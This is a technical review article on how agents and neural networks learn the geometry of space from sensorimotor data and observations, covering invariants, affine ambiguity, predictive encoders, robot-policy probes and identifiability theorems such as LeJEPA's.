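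The count gives the dimension of the group of displacements, not of space itself. A plane has two dimensions but three independent rigid motions, and ordinary space has three dimensions but six. Different groups can also give the same number. In *A Non-linear Approach*, the agent is a head that rotates about a fixed centre and has two rotating eyes, which makes nine angles. It looks at three lamps that each move in two dimensions on the surface of a sphere. The count is 9 + 6 − 12 = 3, the same as for the flat world, though the shared motions are now the three rotations of the head. To tell the two cases apart, the agent would have to find out how its motions combine. Two shifts in a plane have the same result in either order, but two rotations about different axes usually don't.

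In *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues ran a more ambitious simulation, using a rat's head with eyes, ears and whiskers among nine light sources. The rat could open and close its pupils and eyelids. The algorithm sent out 300 motor signals and received 300 sensory signals, all random mixtures of the underlying quantities. It found 14 dimensions for the body, 27 for the environment (three for each light source) and 35 for both together. The body and environment therefore shared 6 dimensions (14 + 27 − 35), the number of dimensions of rigid motion in ordinary space. Pupil and eyelid movements were not among them because the lights never dimmed. The algorithm also found the motor commands for the six shared dimensions, and these moved the head rigidly.

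The random mixing did no harm, because compensation depends only on whether two sensations are the same. If someone rewired the rat's nerves according to a fixed code that kept different sensations different, any two sensations that matched before would still match.

In practice the count is fragile, because the formula applies to tiny changes and the set of sensations curves over larger movements. Laflaquière and colleagues found that, in their simulation of the head, a linear estimate worked well for movements of up to a millionth of a degree and got steadily worse as the movements grew. A standard nonlinear method found neither *m* nor *b* correctly at any size of movement, and they proposed changing how the agent explores instead.

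### The same place and the same step

An agent can't work out from the number of dimensions alone which postures put its sensor in the same place, or which movements move it equally far. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz derive two *sensorimotor invariants* that provide this information. These are relations between movements and sensations that hold whatever the environment contains.

Let *p* be the position of the sensor relative to the agent's base, and ε the state of the environment. Together they determine the sensation, *s* = *g*(*p*, ε). The derivation rests on two assumptions. One is that shifting the whole environment by δ has the same effect on the sensation as shifting the sensor by −δ:

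$$g(p,\, \varepsilon + \delta) = g(p - \delta,\, \varepsilon)$$

The other is that within a given environment, different positions give different sensations.

The *topological invariant* follows almost immediately. If two postures give the same sensation in the same environment, they must put the sensor in the same position. If *g* and its inverse are also continuous, small differences in sensation correspond to small differences in position. The agent can therefore learn which postures put the sensor in nearby positions, even when their motor settings are very different.

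Taken literally, the assumption that no two positions look alike is false in most rooms, since two stretches of blank wall can look identical. But the agent can tell nearby positions from distant ones by comparing many environments, because nearby positions give similar sensations in all of them and distant positions do so only in some. If places look alike in every environment the agent meets, it cannot tell them apart. Terekhov and O'Regan cite a classic experiment in which kittens raised among vertical stripes were blind to the displacement of horizontal objects.

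In *Discovering space*, the simulated arm has four joints but its sensor has only three degrees of freedom, so each placement of the sensor corresponds to a loop of postures. If the agent treats each loop as one point, it gets the topology of the sensor's possible placements. For a similar arm, Laflaquière and colleagues found that this topology was a plane combined with a circle. The plane represents the sensor's position, and the circle represents its orientation, which returns to the start after a full turn.

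The *metric invariant* requires the environment to move. Suppose the sensor sees a doorway from position *p*₁ and a window from *p*₂. The whole room then shifts by δ, and the agent searches until it gets the same two views again, now from *p*₁′ and *p*₂′. Applying the first assumption and then the second gives

$$g(p_1', \varepsilon + \delta) = g(p_1, \varepsilon) \;\Rightarrow\; g(p_1' - \delta, \varepsilon) = g(p_1, \varepsilon) \;\Rightarrow\; p_1' = p_1 + \delta$$

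and likewise *p*₂′ = *p*₂ + δ. Subtracting one from the other removes δ:

$$p_2' - p_1' = p_2 - p_1$$

Suppose the agent sees the doorway from (0, 0) and the window from (1, 0). If the room then moves two metres north, the agent sees the doorway again from (0, 2) and the window from (1, 2). It never sees these coordinates, but it learns that two different changes of posture produce the same displacement of the sensor, because both replace the view of the doorway with the view of the window. The room has to stay still within each pair of views and move between the pairs. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz could switch this condition on and off when they trained networks on such data.

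### Why east and north stay incomparable

Suppose the agent forms a representation *h*(*p*) that respects the metric invariant fully, so that equal displacements always produce equal changes in the activations. Write *D*(*v*) for the change that a displacement *v* produces, wherever it starts. A displacement *v* followed by another, *w*, produces *D*(*v*) + *D*(*w*), so *D*(*v* + *w*) = *D*(*v*) + *D*(*w*). The only continuous functions with this property are linear, and therefore

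$$h(p) = Ap + b$$

for some matrix *A* and some fixed vector *b*. As long as the room only shifts and never turns, nothing narrows this down further, because every *A* and every *b* satisfies the invariant. Even *A* = 0 does. It gives all places the same vector, so equal displacements produce equal changes of zero. The topological invariant rules this out, since it requires different places to have different vectors.

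In a plane, the four numbers in *A* determine the map's overall scale, its orientation, how much more it stretches one direction than another, and which direction that is. A map is no worse for being in unknown units or the wrong way up, so the first two are harmless. The other two prevent lengths in different directions from being compared. For example, the representation (3*x*, *y*) satisfies both invariants perfectly, but an agent using it to find the nearer of two chargers could go to the farther one.

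Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz say in a footnote that an affine transformation "preserves topology and distance ratios". It preserves topology only if *A* loses no direction. It preserves distance ratios only along the same line or parallel lines, so the claim does not cover the two chargers, which lie in different directions. Their experiment is still consistent with the theory, because their metric score ignores affine distortion and so a good score does not require more structure than the invariant can supply. They call this structure "metric regularity", which is a weaker claim than "metric", and Laflaquière (2020) uses the same term for a later predictive agent in *Emergence of Spatial Coordinates via Exploration*.

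In *Discovering space*, Laflaquière and colleagues used a weaker constraint. They adjusted the distances between the agent's representations until equal displacements had equal lengths, but did not require them to have the same direction. A corridor bent into a half circle also satisfies this constraint. In two dimensions, the resulting layout was very nearly an affine copy of the sensor's true positions. In three dimensions, it was a bent sheet on which long distances were too short. They explain that the constraint makes the opposite sides of every grid square equal but does not constrain the diagonals.

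The agent then planned reaching movements along the shortest path in its representation. Before the adjustment, the sensor moved along curves, and afterwards it moved in straight lines. This is good evidence of an affine map, but the test could not have revealed a stretch, because stretching keeps straight lines straight.

An agent in one dimension doesn't have this problem. In *Learning abstract perceptual notions*, Terekhov and O'Regan (2014) simulated an agent that moves two light sensors along a line with a muscle, whose length it senses on a very distorted scale. After 191 shifts, it could convert the muscle readings to a scale linearly related to true position. They describe the agent's encoding of its own displacements as isometric to external space, which is right except for the unit of length.

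### What turning adds

Laflaquière and colleagues suggest that an agent that also observed rotations might discover how its different distances are related. Algebra supports this suggestion. If the room turns by a rotation *R* and shifts by *t*, and the agent can turn its sensor to match, the old view from *p* returns at *Rp* + *t*. Two old views that were a displacement *v* apart are now *Rv* apart, because *t* cancels. The agent can treat *v* and *Rv* as the same separation in two orientations, so it needs a measure of length that gives both the same value.

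An *inner product* is a rule that assigns lengths and angles to vectors. For a change *u* in the activations it gives the squared length *u*ᵀ*Gu*, where *G* is a symmetric matrix. Ordinary straight-line distance is the case where *G* is the identity matrix *I*. Since *u* = *Av*, the same rule applied to displacements in the world has the matrix *H* = *A*ᵀ*GA*, and the two orientations of the rod have equal length only if *R*ᵀ*HR* = *H*. For a quarter turn in the plane this condition reads

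$$\begin{pmatrix} r & -q \\ -q & p \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} p & q \\ q & r \end{pmatrix}$$

where *p*, *q* and *r* are now the entries of *H*. So *p* = *r* and *q* = 0, which makes *H* a multiple of the identity, *kI*. It follows that

$$G = k\,(AA^{\top})^{-1}$$

One quarter turn is therefore enough to determine the inner product in a plane, except for the scale *k*. In three dimensions, the agent needs turns about more than one axis. For the stretched plane (3*x*, *y*), the squared length of a change (*u*₁, *u*₂) is *k*(*u*₁²/9 + *u*₂²). A metre east changes the activations by (3, 0) and a metre north by (0, 1), and both changes have squared length *k*. The agent can discover this without measuring distances, because two views that differ by (3, 0) before the quarter turn differ by (0, 1) after it.

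The method in *Discovering space* could not have used this information directly, because it gives the same length to every movement that compensates for a given change in the environment. When a room turns, a sensor far from the centre of rotation has to travel farther to compensate than one close to it. Comparing the gap between two views before and after the turn avoids the problem.

Rotations let the agent recover the right distances, but the straight-line distance between activations can still be wrong. In the stretched plane, a quarter turn of the room takes a change (*u*₁, *u*₂) to (−3*u*₂, *u*₁/3). This operation is linear, and a network can predict the next view with it as accurately as with a true rotation. The distances are correct under *G*, but a researcher who measures straight-line distance between the vectors is using *I* instead. *G* and *I* agree, up to scale, only if something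 in the architecture or the training makes the network represent a turn of the room as a rotation of its activations.

Some agents could have a concept of position but not of length. Terekhov and O'Regan imagine an agent that can stretch its retina, in an environment that often stretches too, and point out that it would count stretching as a displacement, along with shifts and turns. A stretch along one direction preserves no inner product, because the inner product would have to give a rod the same length before and after the rod was stretched.

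### A space made of notes

These derivations began by placing an agent in physical space and then asked what it could learn. Terekhov and O'Regan argue that the starting assumption is unnecessary. In their simplest example, an agent slides a single light sensor along a line with a muscle. It senses the length of the muscle as a reading π(*x*), a distorted function of the sensor's position *x*. When the environment shifts by δ, the agent pairs each old reading *r* with the new reading at which the light looks the same. The pairs define a function

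$$\varphi(r) = \pi\big(\pi^{-1}(r) + \delta\big)$$

This formula includes neither the environment's contents nor the agent's starting position. The agent finds one function for each size of shift and can use these functions as its concept of displacement.

Terekhov and O'Regan then remove physical space and keep only the conditions the construction needs. The agent must be able to change some variable *x*, which need not be a place, and sense it through a reversible function. In a given environment, *x* must determine the agent's sensations. The environment must also change fairly often in ways that amount to transformations of *x*, and these transformations must apply to all environments alike and form a group.

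Terekhov and O'Regan describe an agent that lives among sounds and cannot move. It has one hair cell, like those in the ear, and it can stiffen the cell's attachment to tune it to different frequencies. It senses the stiffness and how strongly the cell vibrates. Someone is playing a piano exercise in which each chord often returns at a higher or lower pitch. The agent finds the same functions φ for single notes and for chords, and so builds a space in which chords are objects and transposition moves them. Transposing multiplies frequencies, so distance in this space is musical interval. The step from 220 to 330 hertz equals the step from 440 to 660, since both are a fifth. Terekhov and O'Regan write that a piece of music would be like a silent film to this agent, and they call its notion of space "incorrect" because it corresponds to pitch. They conclude that our own impression of space could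 likewise be a construct that simplifies our sensations, and that there may be no physical space at all.

The thought experiment shows that an agent cannot tell from these invariants whether it lives in physical space or in something else with the same structure. It is much weaker evidence that the agent invents the structure. The mathematician Felix Klein defined a geometry as a set of positions together with a group of transformations that act on it, and Terekhov and O'Regan's requirements include both. The thought experiment therefore replaces physical space with another space, a line of pitches, and the agent recovers its geometry correctly. If the pianist hit keys at random, the agent would have no repeated transpositions to learn from and would not arrive at a space of pitches.

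The functions φ go on working in environments that the agent has never met, though a mere summary of its past sensations would not be expected to fit new ones. Something outside the agent must account for this, and it must have at least the structure of the group. Terekhov and O'Regan could therefore not dismiss *x* as just a convenient description of the agent's inputs that need not correspond to anything. Whether sharing that structure is enough to make the agent's representation *about* the thing outside it is a separate question.

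## Agents that learned space by moving

The agents described so far deliberately search for postures that bring back an earlier view. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz instead move a simulated camera arm at random while a network learns to predict the next image. They hypothesized that the two invariants make prediction easier, so a network trained only to predict should learn a code for posture that respects them.

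### Predicting a view from two postures

The encoder, a small network with layers of 150, 100 and 50 units, turns the motor values *m* into a vector *h* of three numbers. It runs twice for each prediction, once on the current motor values and once on the next ones. A separate predictor receives both vectors and the current image *s*ₜ, and outputs a guess at the next image:

$$\tilde{s}_{t+1} = \text{Pred}(h_t,\, h_{t+1},\, s_t), \qquad \text{Loss} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left|\tilde{s}_{t+1}^{(k)} - s_{t+1}^{(k)}\right|^2$$

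Here *K* is the number of transitions, 150,000 in the main experiments. The two copies of the encoder share their weights, so a posture gets the same vector whether it is the arm's current posture or its next one. The loss has no spatial term, and images can influence *h* only through prediction errors. The program also discards the layout of the image by flattening the pixels into a list without marking which ones are neighbours.

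Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz also built a simpler world, a grid of 10 by 10 squares. Each square gives the sensor four numbers that vary smoothly across the grid. The sensor can reach a 5 by 5 window around the agent's base. One motor sets the sensor's row and another its column, both on a distorted scale, and a third motor does nothing. Opposite edges of the grid join, so the world is a *torus* and has no borders. The arm works in a walled room 7 units wide with 16 objects. Its three segments are each half a unit long, and the camera keeps facing the same way as they turn.

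The experiments differed in when the surroundings moved. In one regime they shifted during each transition, so the current and next images came from different arrangements. In another they never moved, and in the third they shifted only between transitions. Moving the room is equivalent to moving the agent's base, so an agent in surroundings that never move has a fixed base. The third regime is like standing somewhere and looking around, then walking elsewhere with closed eyes and looking around again.

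Each combination of world and regime had 50 runs, with new random surroundings for each run.

| When the surroundings move | Grid world | Arm in a room |
|---|---|---|
| During each transition | Arbitrary vectors | Rough topology |
| Never | Topology, but uneven distances | Topology, twisted in some rooms |
| Between transitions | Nearly an affine copy of the positions | Nearly an affine copy, sometimes bent into the third dimension |

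The last two rows differ because, in a room that never moves, each posture always goes with the same image, so the predictor can ignore the current image and memorise one picture per posture. That task doesn't favour a code in which equal displacements produce equal steps. If the room moves between transitions, the next posture alone is a poor predictor of the next image. The network has to work out from the current image which part of the room is in view, then allow for the displacement. With an affine code, the difference *h*ₜ₊₁ − *h*ₜ is the same for a given displacement wherever it starts, and the predictor's first layer can compute it by subtraction, whereas with most other codes the predictor would need a different rule for each starting posture.

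The pattern held when the researchers gave the agents six motors, and when they used 25 numbers for the representation instead of three. They expected this because they thought a spatial code would help an agent predict transitions it had not yet experienced. But they didn't measure how well the networks predicted outside the training data, so this explanation remains untested. Each network also learned in a single room, so it never had to use the same code for rooms with different contents.

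### What the two scores miss

To score topology, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz took a regular sample of *N* motor settings and compared the distances between their vectors with the distances between the true sensor positions *p*:

$$D_{topo} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} \frac{|h_i - h_j|}{\max_{kl}|h_k - h_l|}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{-50\,|p_i - p_j|}{\max_{kl}|p_k - p_l|}\right)$$

The exponential gives a high weight to pairs of nearby positions, so the score is large when the encoder puts neighbours far apart. The score does not directly penalise putting distant places close together. Folding a map down the middle destroys its topology by putting distant places on top of each other, but it keeps neighbours together. The score rises only a little, and only because the largest encoded distance, which is in the denominator, shrinks.

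The factor of 50 also makes the score extremely local. The grid-world test used 125 motor settings, five for each of the 25 squares. Adjacent squares are 1 unit apart and opposite corners 5.66, so a pair of settings on adjacent squares has a weight of about 0.00014, against 1 for a pair on the same square. In this world, *D*_topo therefore measures almost exclusively whether the five settings for a square get the same vector. An encoder that gave them the same vector but shuffled the 25 squares at random would still score close to zero. A low score does show that the encoder learned to ignore the useless motor. The evidence that neighbouring squares stay neighbours comes from plots of the representation and from the other score.

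That score, *D*_metric, starts with a linear regression of the true positions on the vectors, and then compares distances:

$$D_{metric} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\Big|\,|h_i^{(p)} - h_j^{(p)}| - |p_i - p_j|\,\Big|}{\max_{kl}|p_k - p_l|}, \qquad h^{(p)} = Ah + b$$

*D*_metric uses a regression because the invariants leave an affine map undetermined, which makes it a form of linear-probe error. Even when the score is zero, *h* may vary in directions that *A* discards. In some of the arm's runs, the sheet of vectors curved into the third dimension, although the regression still recovered the positions. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz explain that the predictor's first layer can discard that dimension just as the regression does, so training does not push the sheet to become flat. *Unsupervised Emergence of Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz, 2018),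 an earlier version of the study, also ran the regression from positions to vectors, which is a better check for such bending.

The regression is also fitted and scored on the same points. This hardly matters with three numbers per vector, but with 25 the regression has 26 coefficients per coordinate and only 25 squares to place. In principle it could then fit any arrangement perfectly, like the probe on the one-hot corridor. The regimes still differed in the same way, which suggests the encoders didn't spread the squares over all 25 dimensions.

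### Walls and look-alike places

In the arm's world, some topology appeared even when the room moved during every transition. The network cannot then predict the next image, so it minimises squared error by outputting the average of all the images that go with the next posture. This average is the same for every posture on the torus, but it depends on the posture in a walled room, because a camera on an arm stretched to the right never captures the far left of the room, however the room shifts. The average image changes smoothly with the camera's position, so training favours similar vectors for neighbouring postures even if the network learns only these averages. Real rooms have walls too, so outside the grid world a rough map is weak evidence that an agent learned from the effects of its own movements.

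If the room never changes and two distant positions give nearly the same image, the encoder can give them the same vector without making its predictions less accurate. The surface formed by the vectors then twists to bring the two positions together. As in the theory, comparing several arrangements of the room removes the ambiguity.

### Distances measured in actions

An agent can also estimate the distance between two places by comparing its routes from each to a common goal. Stober, Miikkulainen and Kuipers, in *Learning Geometry from Sensorimotor Experience*, call this *sensorimotor embedding*. The agent learns a good policy for reaching some recognisable view and records the actions it takes from each starting place. The distance between two places is the difference that remains between their action sequences after stretching them in time to match as well as possible. Multidimensional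 scaling, a standard technique, then finds points on a plane whose distances fit these numbers.

The method compares only actions and uses perception only to choose them. In one test, a simulated eye moved over a photograph, seeing one patch of 128 by 128 pixels at a time. Positions inferred from pixel differences alone had a Procrustes error of 0.80. When positions were inferred from action sequences instead, the error fell as the policy improved, from 0.20 for an eye that followed brightness gradients to 0.05 for a hand-coded policy and 0.01 for a learned policy that jumped to the goal in one movement.

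This recovers the map up to a similarity, which Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's agents could not do. But Stober and colleagues' agent starts with more information, because its motor commands already contain distances. If a single jump takes the eye to the goal, that jump gives the eye's coordinates relative to the goal, in pixels. An arm's joint commands don't give distances this way when the same joint movement shifts the camera by different amounts in different postures.

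The choice of goal matters as well. One of their grid worlds had a barrier between adjacent squares. A method that added up short steps could not reproduce the layout in two dimensions, because it measured the distance between squares on either side of the barrier as the length of the walk around it. Sensorimotor embedding put these squares close together, presumably because their routes to the goal used much the same moves. If the goal had been behind one side of the barrier, the routes would have differed and so would the map. Walking distance is arguably more useful to an agent choosing a route. Stober (2015), in *Sensorimotor Embedding*, notes a related limitation: two states that need exactly the same actions get a distance of zero.

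### Does the learner have to act?

These experiments suggest that movement helps. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, argue that for one kind of representation it is necessary. They start from a definition that Irina Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2018. A *symmetry* *g* is a reversible change of the world, such as a shift by one step, and a representation *f* respects it if there is a matching operation on the vectors:

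$$f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w)$$

This property is called *equivariance*. The metric invariant is a special case, in which a given shift of the sensor always adds the same vector to the representation.

An agent that can change colour along a cycle could be in either of two worlds. In one, an action takes it from red to green to blue and back to red. In the other, the same action takes it from red to blue to green and back to red. Both worlds contain the same three states, so they can produce the same collection of still images. But an operation on the vectors that matches the action in one world gives the wrong colour in the other, so a learner that has only unordered images cannot know which operation is right. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues state a minimum number of such alternative worlds, which comes to five for three colours. There is only one alternative, because starting the same cycle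 at a different colour does not change what the action does, but one is enough for the argument.

The theorem rules out a guarantee and assumes nothing about how images relate to states. In practice, nearby positions usually give similar images, and a learner can exploit that. In their own experiment, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a standard image-compressing network on still pictures of a disc in a plane whose opposite edges join, and it recovered the disc's two coordinates up to scale. The stills could not show the effect of moving, including that a disc leaving on the right comes back on the left. To make that effect linear, the representation needs four numbers, two for a circle in each direction, and the network learned such a code only from transitions.

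"Interaction" in their title means training on triples of an image, an action and the next image. The proof doesn't require the learner to choose the action, so passive video with a record of the camera's motion is enough if it contains the relevant movements. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's data doesn't depend on chosen actions either. Their arm moved at random, and they point out that the motor values could be readings of the body's posture instead of commands, so an arm that someone else pushed around would also work. Choosing actions still helps, because an agent that can't distinguish two worlds can look for a transition that would.

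Space is harder to learn from video without a record of motion. If the three-colour agent steps forwards and backwards equally often, the order of the frames can't distinguish the two worlds, because every colour follows every other in both. With four or more colours, only neighbours on the cycle follow each other, so the video determines the cycle except for its direction. The learned map may therefore be a mirror image of the true one, which is harmless.

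*Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation* (Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2020) shows that a network can infer the actions without being given them. For each pair of images, a small network selects one of several learnable rotations to apply to the first image's vector. It is rewarded according to how much closer the rotation brings that vector to the second image's vector. Painter and colleagues measured whether horizontal and vertical moves changed independent parts of the vector, on a scale where 1 is ideal. Their method scored 0.96, compared with 0.99 for a network that received the true actions and between 0.54 and 0.89 for standard networks trained without transitions.

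So inferred motion can replace known motion, but this required two assumptions. The designers specified in advance that the actions were rotations on circles. Consecutive frames also had to be separated by few actions, and the network recovered the true rotation angles steadily less accurately as that number grew. In the limit, the frames are just unordered images, and the theorem applies again.

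A designer can also build the symmetry into the network, so that rotating the world must also rotate the activations. Wang (2026) proves in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* that the relative prediction error of such a network is the same at every orientation if the world itself has the symmetry. On recorded movements of real robot grippers, its error was the same at orientations left out of training as at those included, while the error of a larger ordinary network grew elevenfold. However, the geometry comes from the designer, and the error can be the same at every orientation and still be high. In Wang's three-dimensional task, it was 0.43 at every orientation, where predicting no change would give an error of 1.

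### Gripper and target positions in robot policies

Current robot policies learn from recorded actions on a much larger scale. *Vision-language-action models* take camera images and a written instruction, and output movements. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines the geometry inside one of them, MolmoBot. Its vision-language part receives the instruction and two camera views, but no joint readings. A second part, the action expert, receives the joint readings and computes the movements, using information from the vision-language part at every layer.

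The researchers put the simulated arm in ten poses and the target object in five places in each of 945 scenes, and fitted linear probes to the three coordinates of the gripper and of the target. They limited the probes to one, two or three directions in the vision-language part's activations. Accuracy rose up to three directions and no further, reaching an *R*² of 0.92 for the gripper and 0.75 for the target in houses not used to fit the probes. Some of the target's score comes from the height of the table, which varies between scenes but not within them. With differences between scenes removed, the target's *R*² is 0.57, while the gripper's stays at 0.92.

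To measure the shape of the code, they took pairs of states from the same scene in which only the gripper or only the target had moved. They fitted a map from the displacement in the world to the change in activation within the three directions, first allowing any linear map and then only a rotation with uniform scaling. They then measured each map's relative error on scenes not used for fitting. Mismatched pairs give an error of 1.

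In the vision-language part, a rotation with uniform scaling fitted well for both gripper and target, so the code nearly preserves shape within those three directions. In the action expert, the error for the gripper was 0.04 with a general linear map but 0.29 with a rotation and uniform scaling. The code is stretched here, as in the earlier case of the stretched plane, but less severely. If displacements point equally in all directions, stretching a plane along one axis by a factor of about 1.9 gives an error of 0.29.

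The general linear map's low error of 0.04 mostly follows from the accuracy of the action expert's probe, which had an *R*² of 0.998. If a probe accurately reads position as *p* = *Wa* + *b*, where *a* is the activation vector, then a displacement in the world equals *W* times the change in activation. *W* is invertible within the three directions that the probe reads, so the change in activation there has to be a linear function of the displacement. Only the comparison with a rotation adds information about shape, and it doesn't cover activations outside those three directions.

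For two other policies, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, the researchers used recordings of real robots from DROID, a public collection, and reported no displacement test. Linear probes recovered gripper position with an *R*² between 0.78 and 0.92 across these two models and MolmoBot. By the argument above, world displacements map roughly linearly to activation displacements in the directions the probes use, but how much those maps stretch space is unknown. The recordings do not include the target's true position, so the researchers could study only the gripper's distance from the point where it later closed. They also compared the probed positions between models and found much more similarity than with shuffled targets. They acknowledge that this agreement is partly built in, because every model's probes are trained to predict the same coordinates.

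Other variables show more clearly how a policy's circumstances shape its geometry. MolmoBot represents distance to the target along two nearly perpendicular directions, a coarse one for the approach and a fine one for the last 15 centimetres. Its wrist joint stops 14 degrees short of a full turn, and the action expert represents the joint's angle as an open arc with the ends far apart. When the researchers overrode the limit and turned the joint full circle, the camera images matched those at the start and the vision-language part's activations returned exactly to their starting values. The action expert's activations did not return, because they followed the raw joint reading. The arm in *Discovering space* learned a circular representation because it merged postures that gave the same view, but a policy that imitates demonstrations has no comparable reason to merge the two ends of the wrist's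 range, which the joint limit keeps apart.

It is also unclear how much of MolmoBot's map of positions comes from learning to act. Vision-language-action models are built on networks already trained on huge numbers of images, and DINOv3 contained the positions of people and animals without any training on actions. To find out how much the robot training added, researchers would need to run the same displacement test on the vision-language model before that training.

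## Why observations alone do not settle the geometry

The agents and robot policies in the last section learned from changes in what they observed, mostly with a record of the movements that caused the changes. A learner that gets only the images, in no particular order, can't work out the distances in the world however many it sees, because worlds with different distances can produce exactly the same collection of images.

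What a learner could work out in principle is a question of *identifiability*. A world state is identifiable if the data and the training objective together fix it up to a stated ambiguity. Any two networks that reach the best possible score must then have the same representation, apart from differences of the stated kind. Theorems about identifiability vary in strength:

| A perfect learner may still be wrong by | It must get right |
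|---|---|
| Any continuous, reversible distortion | Topology |
| Uneven stretching along each coordinate | The order of places along each coordinate |
| An affine map | Straight lines and midpoints |
| A rotation, reflection or shift | All distances and angles |
| The order and signs of the coordinates | Distances, and the individual variables |

### A twist that leaves no trace

Suppose a walker's positions form a Gaussian cloud around a base camp, with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre in every direction. We then rotate each position about the camp by 180 degrees per kilometre of distance from it. The point (1, 0) makes a half turn to (−1, 0), (1.5, 0) makes three quarters of a turn to (0, −1.5), and (2, 0) makes a full turn back to where it began. The points that started at (1, 0) and (2, 0) were 1 kilometre apart and are now 3 kilometres apart.

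The cloud as a whole looks the same after the twist, because a round Gaussian has constant density around any ring about its centre and the twist only rotates each ring. A learner that has only the collection of positions therefore can't detect the twist. The twist preserves the topology here because its angle changes smoothly with distance from the centre. If each ring turned by its own random angle, the cloud would still look the same, but neighbours could end up on opposite sides of the camp.

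Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved the general result in a 1999 paper on nonlinear independent component analysis. Even if a learner knows that the hidden variables are statistically independent, it can transform the data into independent variables in many ways, and the data cannot be used to tell which way recovers the true variables.

*Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) studies generative models, which produce observations from a few hidden numbers. Different training runs on the same data give different hidden coordinates, and the straight-line distances between them change too. The paper uses differential geometry to prove that suitably defined distances and angles are identifiable without labels, though it does not try to identify the coordinates themselves. In the usual geometric definition, the length of a path is how far the generated observation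 moves as the hidden numbers follow the path. Two models that generate the same observations therefore give the same lengths, even if their coordinates differ.

But these distances measure differences in appearance. If the sensors produce the twisted cloud, two points 1 kilometre apart are measured as 3 kilometres apart. In a building, a metre of patterned wallpaper would measure longer than a metre of blank wall.

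To recover distances in the world, a learner needs further information, which can come from the order of observations in time, actions (as with the agents that learned by moving), an auxiliary variable recorded with each observation, or known local distances. Known local distances help most directly, because the learner can add up the lengths of short steps to get longer ones. The order of observations in time can provide much the same information if successive observations are about equally far apart everywhere.

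### Keeping successive views close

The twist becomes detectable once the learner has data on which views follow each other. At 1 kilometre from the camp, the twist makes a short step straight outwards 3.3 times as long, because it rotates the step's far end through a larger angle than its near end. Averaged over the whole cloud and all directions, it multiplies the squared length of short steps by 1 + π², or nearly 11. Minimising the distance between successive views therefore favours the untwisted layout, as long as something stops the whole map from shrinking to a point.

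Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun published LeJEPA in 2025. It is a training method for joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn by matching or predicting representations instead of pixels. One part of its loss pulls the representations of two related views together. The other part, called SIGReg, keeps the overall distribution of representations close to a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, so they can't all collapse to the same vector.

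Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove when this recovers the world state. They assume that the state *w* has *N* independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the next state is

$$w' = \rho w + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and η is fresh Gaussian noise, independent of *w*. With ρ = 0.9, each step pulls the state a tenth of the way back to the centre and adds a random displacement with a standard deviation of 0.44. An unknown and possibly very nonlinear process turns each state into an observation, and the encoder must be able to undo it. The learner solves

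$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(w') - h(w)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(w) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The theorem says that this loss is never below 2(1 − ρ)*N*, and that it reaches this value only if

$$h(w) = Qw$$

where *Q* is a rotation or reflection. Every perfect solution therefore preserves all distances between world states. The random displacement acts as a ruler, because it has the same typical size wherever the agent is. An agent that strides across open ground and picks its way slowly through woods would not satisfy this assumption.

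The result also depends on the units of *w*. Suppose the walker ranges three times as far east-west as north-south. To give both coordinates a variance of 1, we divide each by its own spread, so one unit of *w* covers three times as many kilometres east-west as north-south. The theorem then guarantees only an affine map of the terrain, which makes the walker's long, narrow range look round. An agent using this map to choose between two chargers could make the same mistake as with the stretched plane. The map gives correct distances in kilometres, up to scale, only if the agent's positions are equally spread in all directions.

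Klindt and colleagues' theorem about planning needs the same qualification. If plans are scored using only quantities that rotations preserve, such as the distance to a goal, the best plan in the representation is also the best plan in *w*, but it may not be the shortest in kilometres.

### Why bending a coordinate costs correlation

Since the constraint fixes the variance of each activation at 1, keeping successive views close means maximizing each activation's correlation with its next value. The proof shows that linear functions of the state achieve the highest correlation.

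It uses the Hermite polynomials, which for a single coordinate begin *w*, *w*² − 1, *w*³ − 3*w*. On average, one step of the world multiplies the polynomial of degree *k* by ρᵏ. For degree 2 this takes one line to check:

$$\mathbb{E}[w'^2 - 1 \mid w] = \rho^2 w^2 + (1-\rho^2) - 1 = \rho^2 (w^2 - 1)$$

Any activation can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, … of its variance. Parts of different degree don't correlate with each other, even across a step, so the activation's correlation with its next value is

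$$v_1\rho + v_2\rho^2 + v_3\rho^3 + \dots \;\le\; \rho$$

Equality requires *v*₁ = 1. At ρ = 0.9, a linear activation has a correlation of 0.9, while one with a tenth of its variance in the quadratic part has a correlation of 0.891. The difference is small, but a perfect optimizer would still reach the higher value. Every activation must therefore be a linear function of the state. Because the activations must also be uncorrelated with each other, the linear functions together form a rotation or reflection.

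The argument also covers discontinuous maps, including the shuffled floor plan. LeJEPA's loss applies to the representation, not to the output of a later layer, so the shuffled plan has a higher loss than the original.

### Why the world has to be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. It applies to worlds in which the coordinates are independent, their distribution stays the same from one view to the next, and each coordinate changes by a deterministic rule plus independent noise. If every best solution in such a world is linear, the world is Gaussian.

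For other distributions, the best activation is the *slowest feature*, the function of the state that changes least from view to view relative to its overall variance. Researchers have looked for such functions since 2002 under the name slow feature analysis. If the steps are small and the state has density *p*, the slowest feature φ satisfies

$$\frac{K}{p}\,\big(p\,\varphi'\big)' = -\lambda\,\varphi$$

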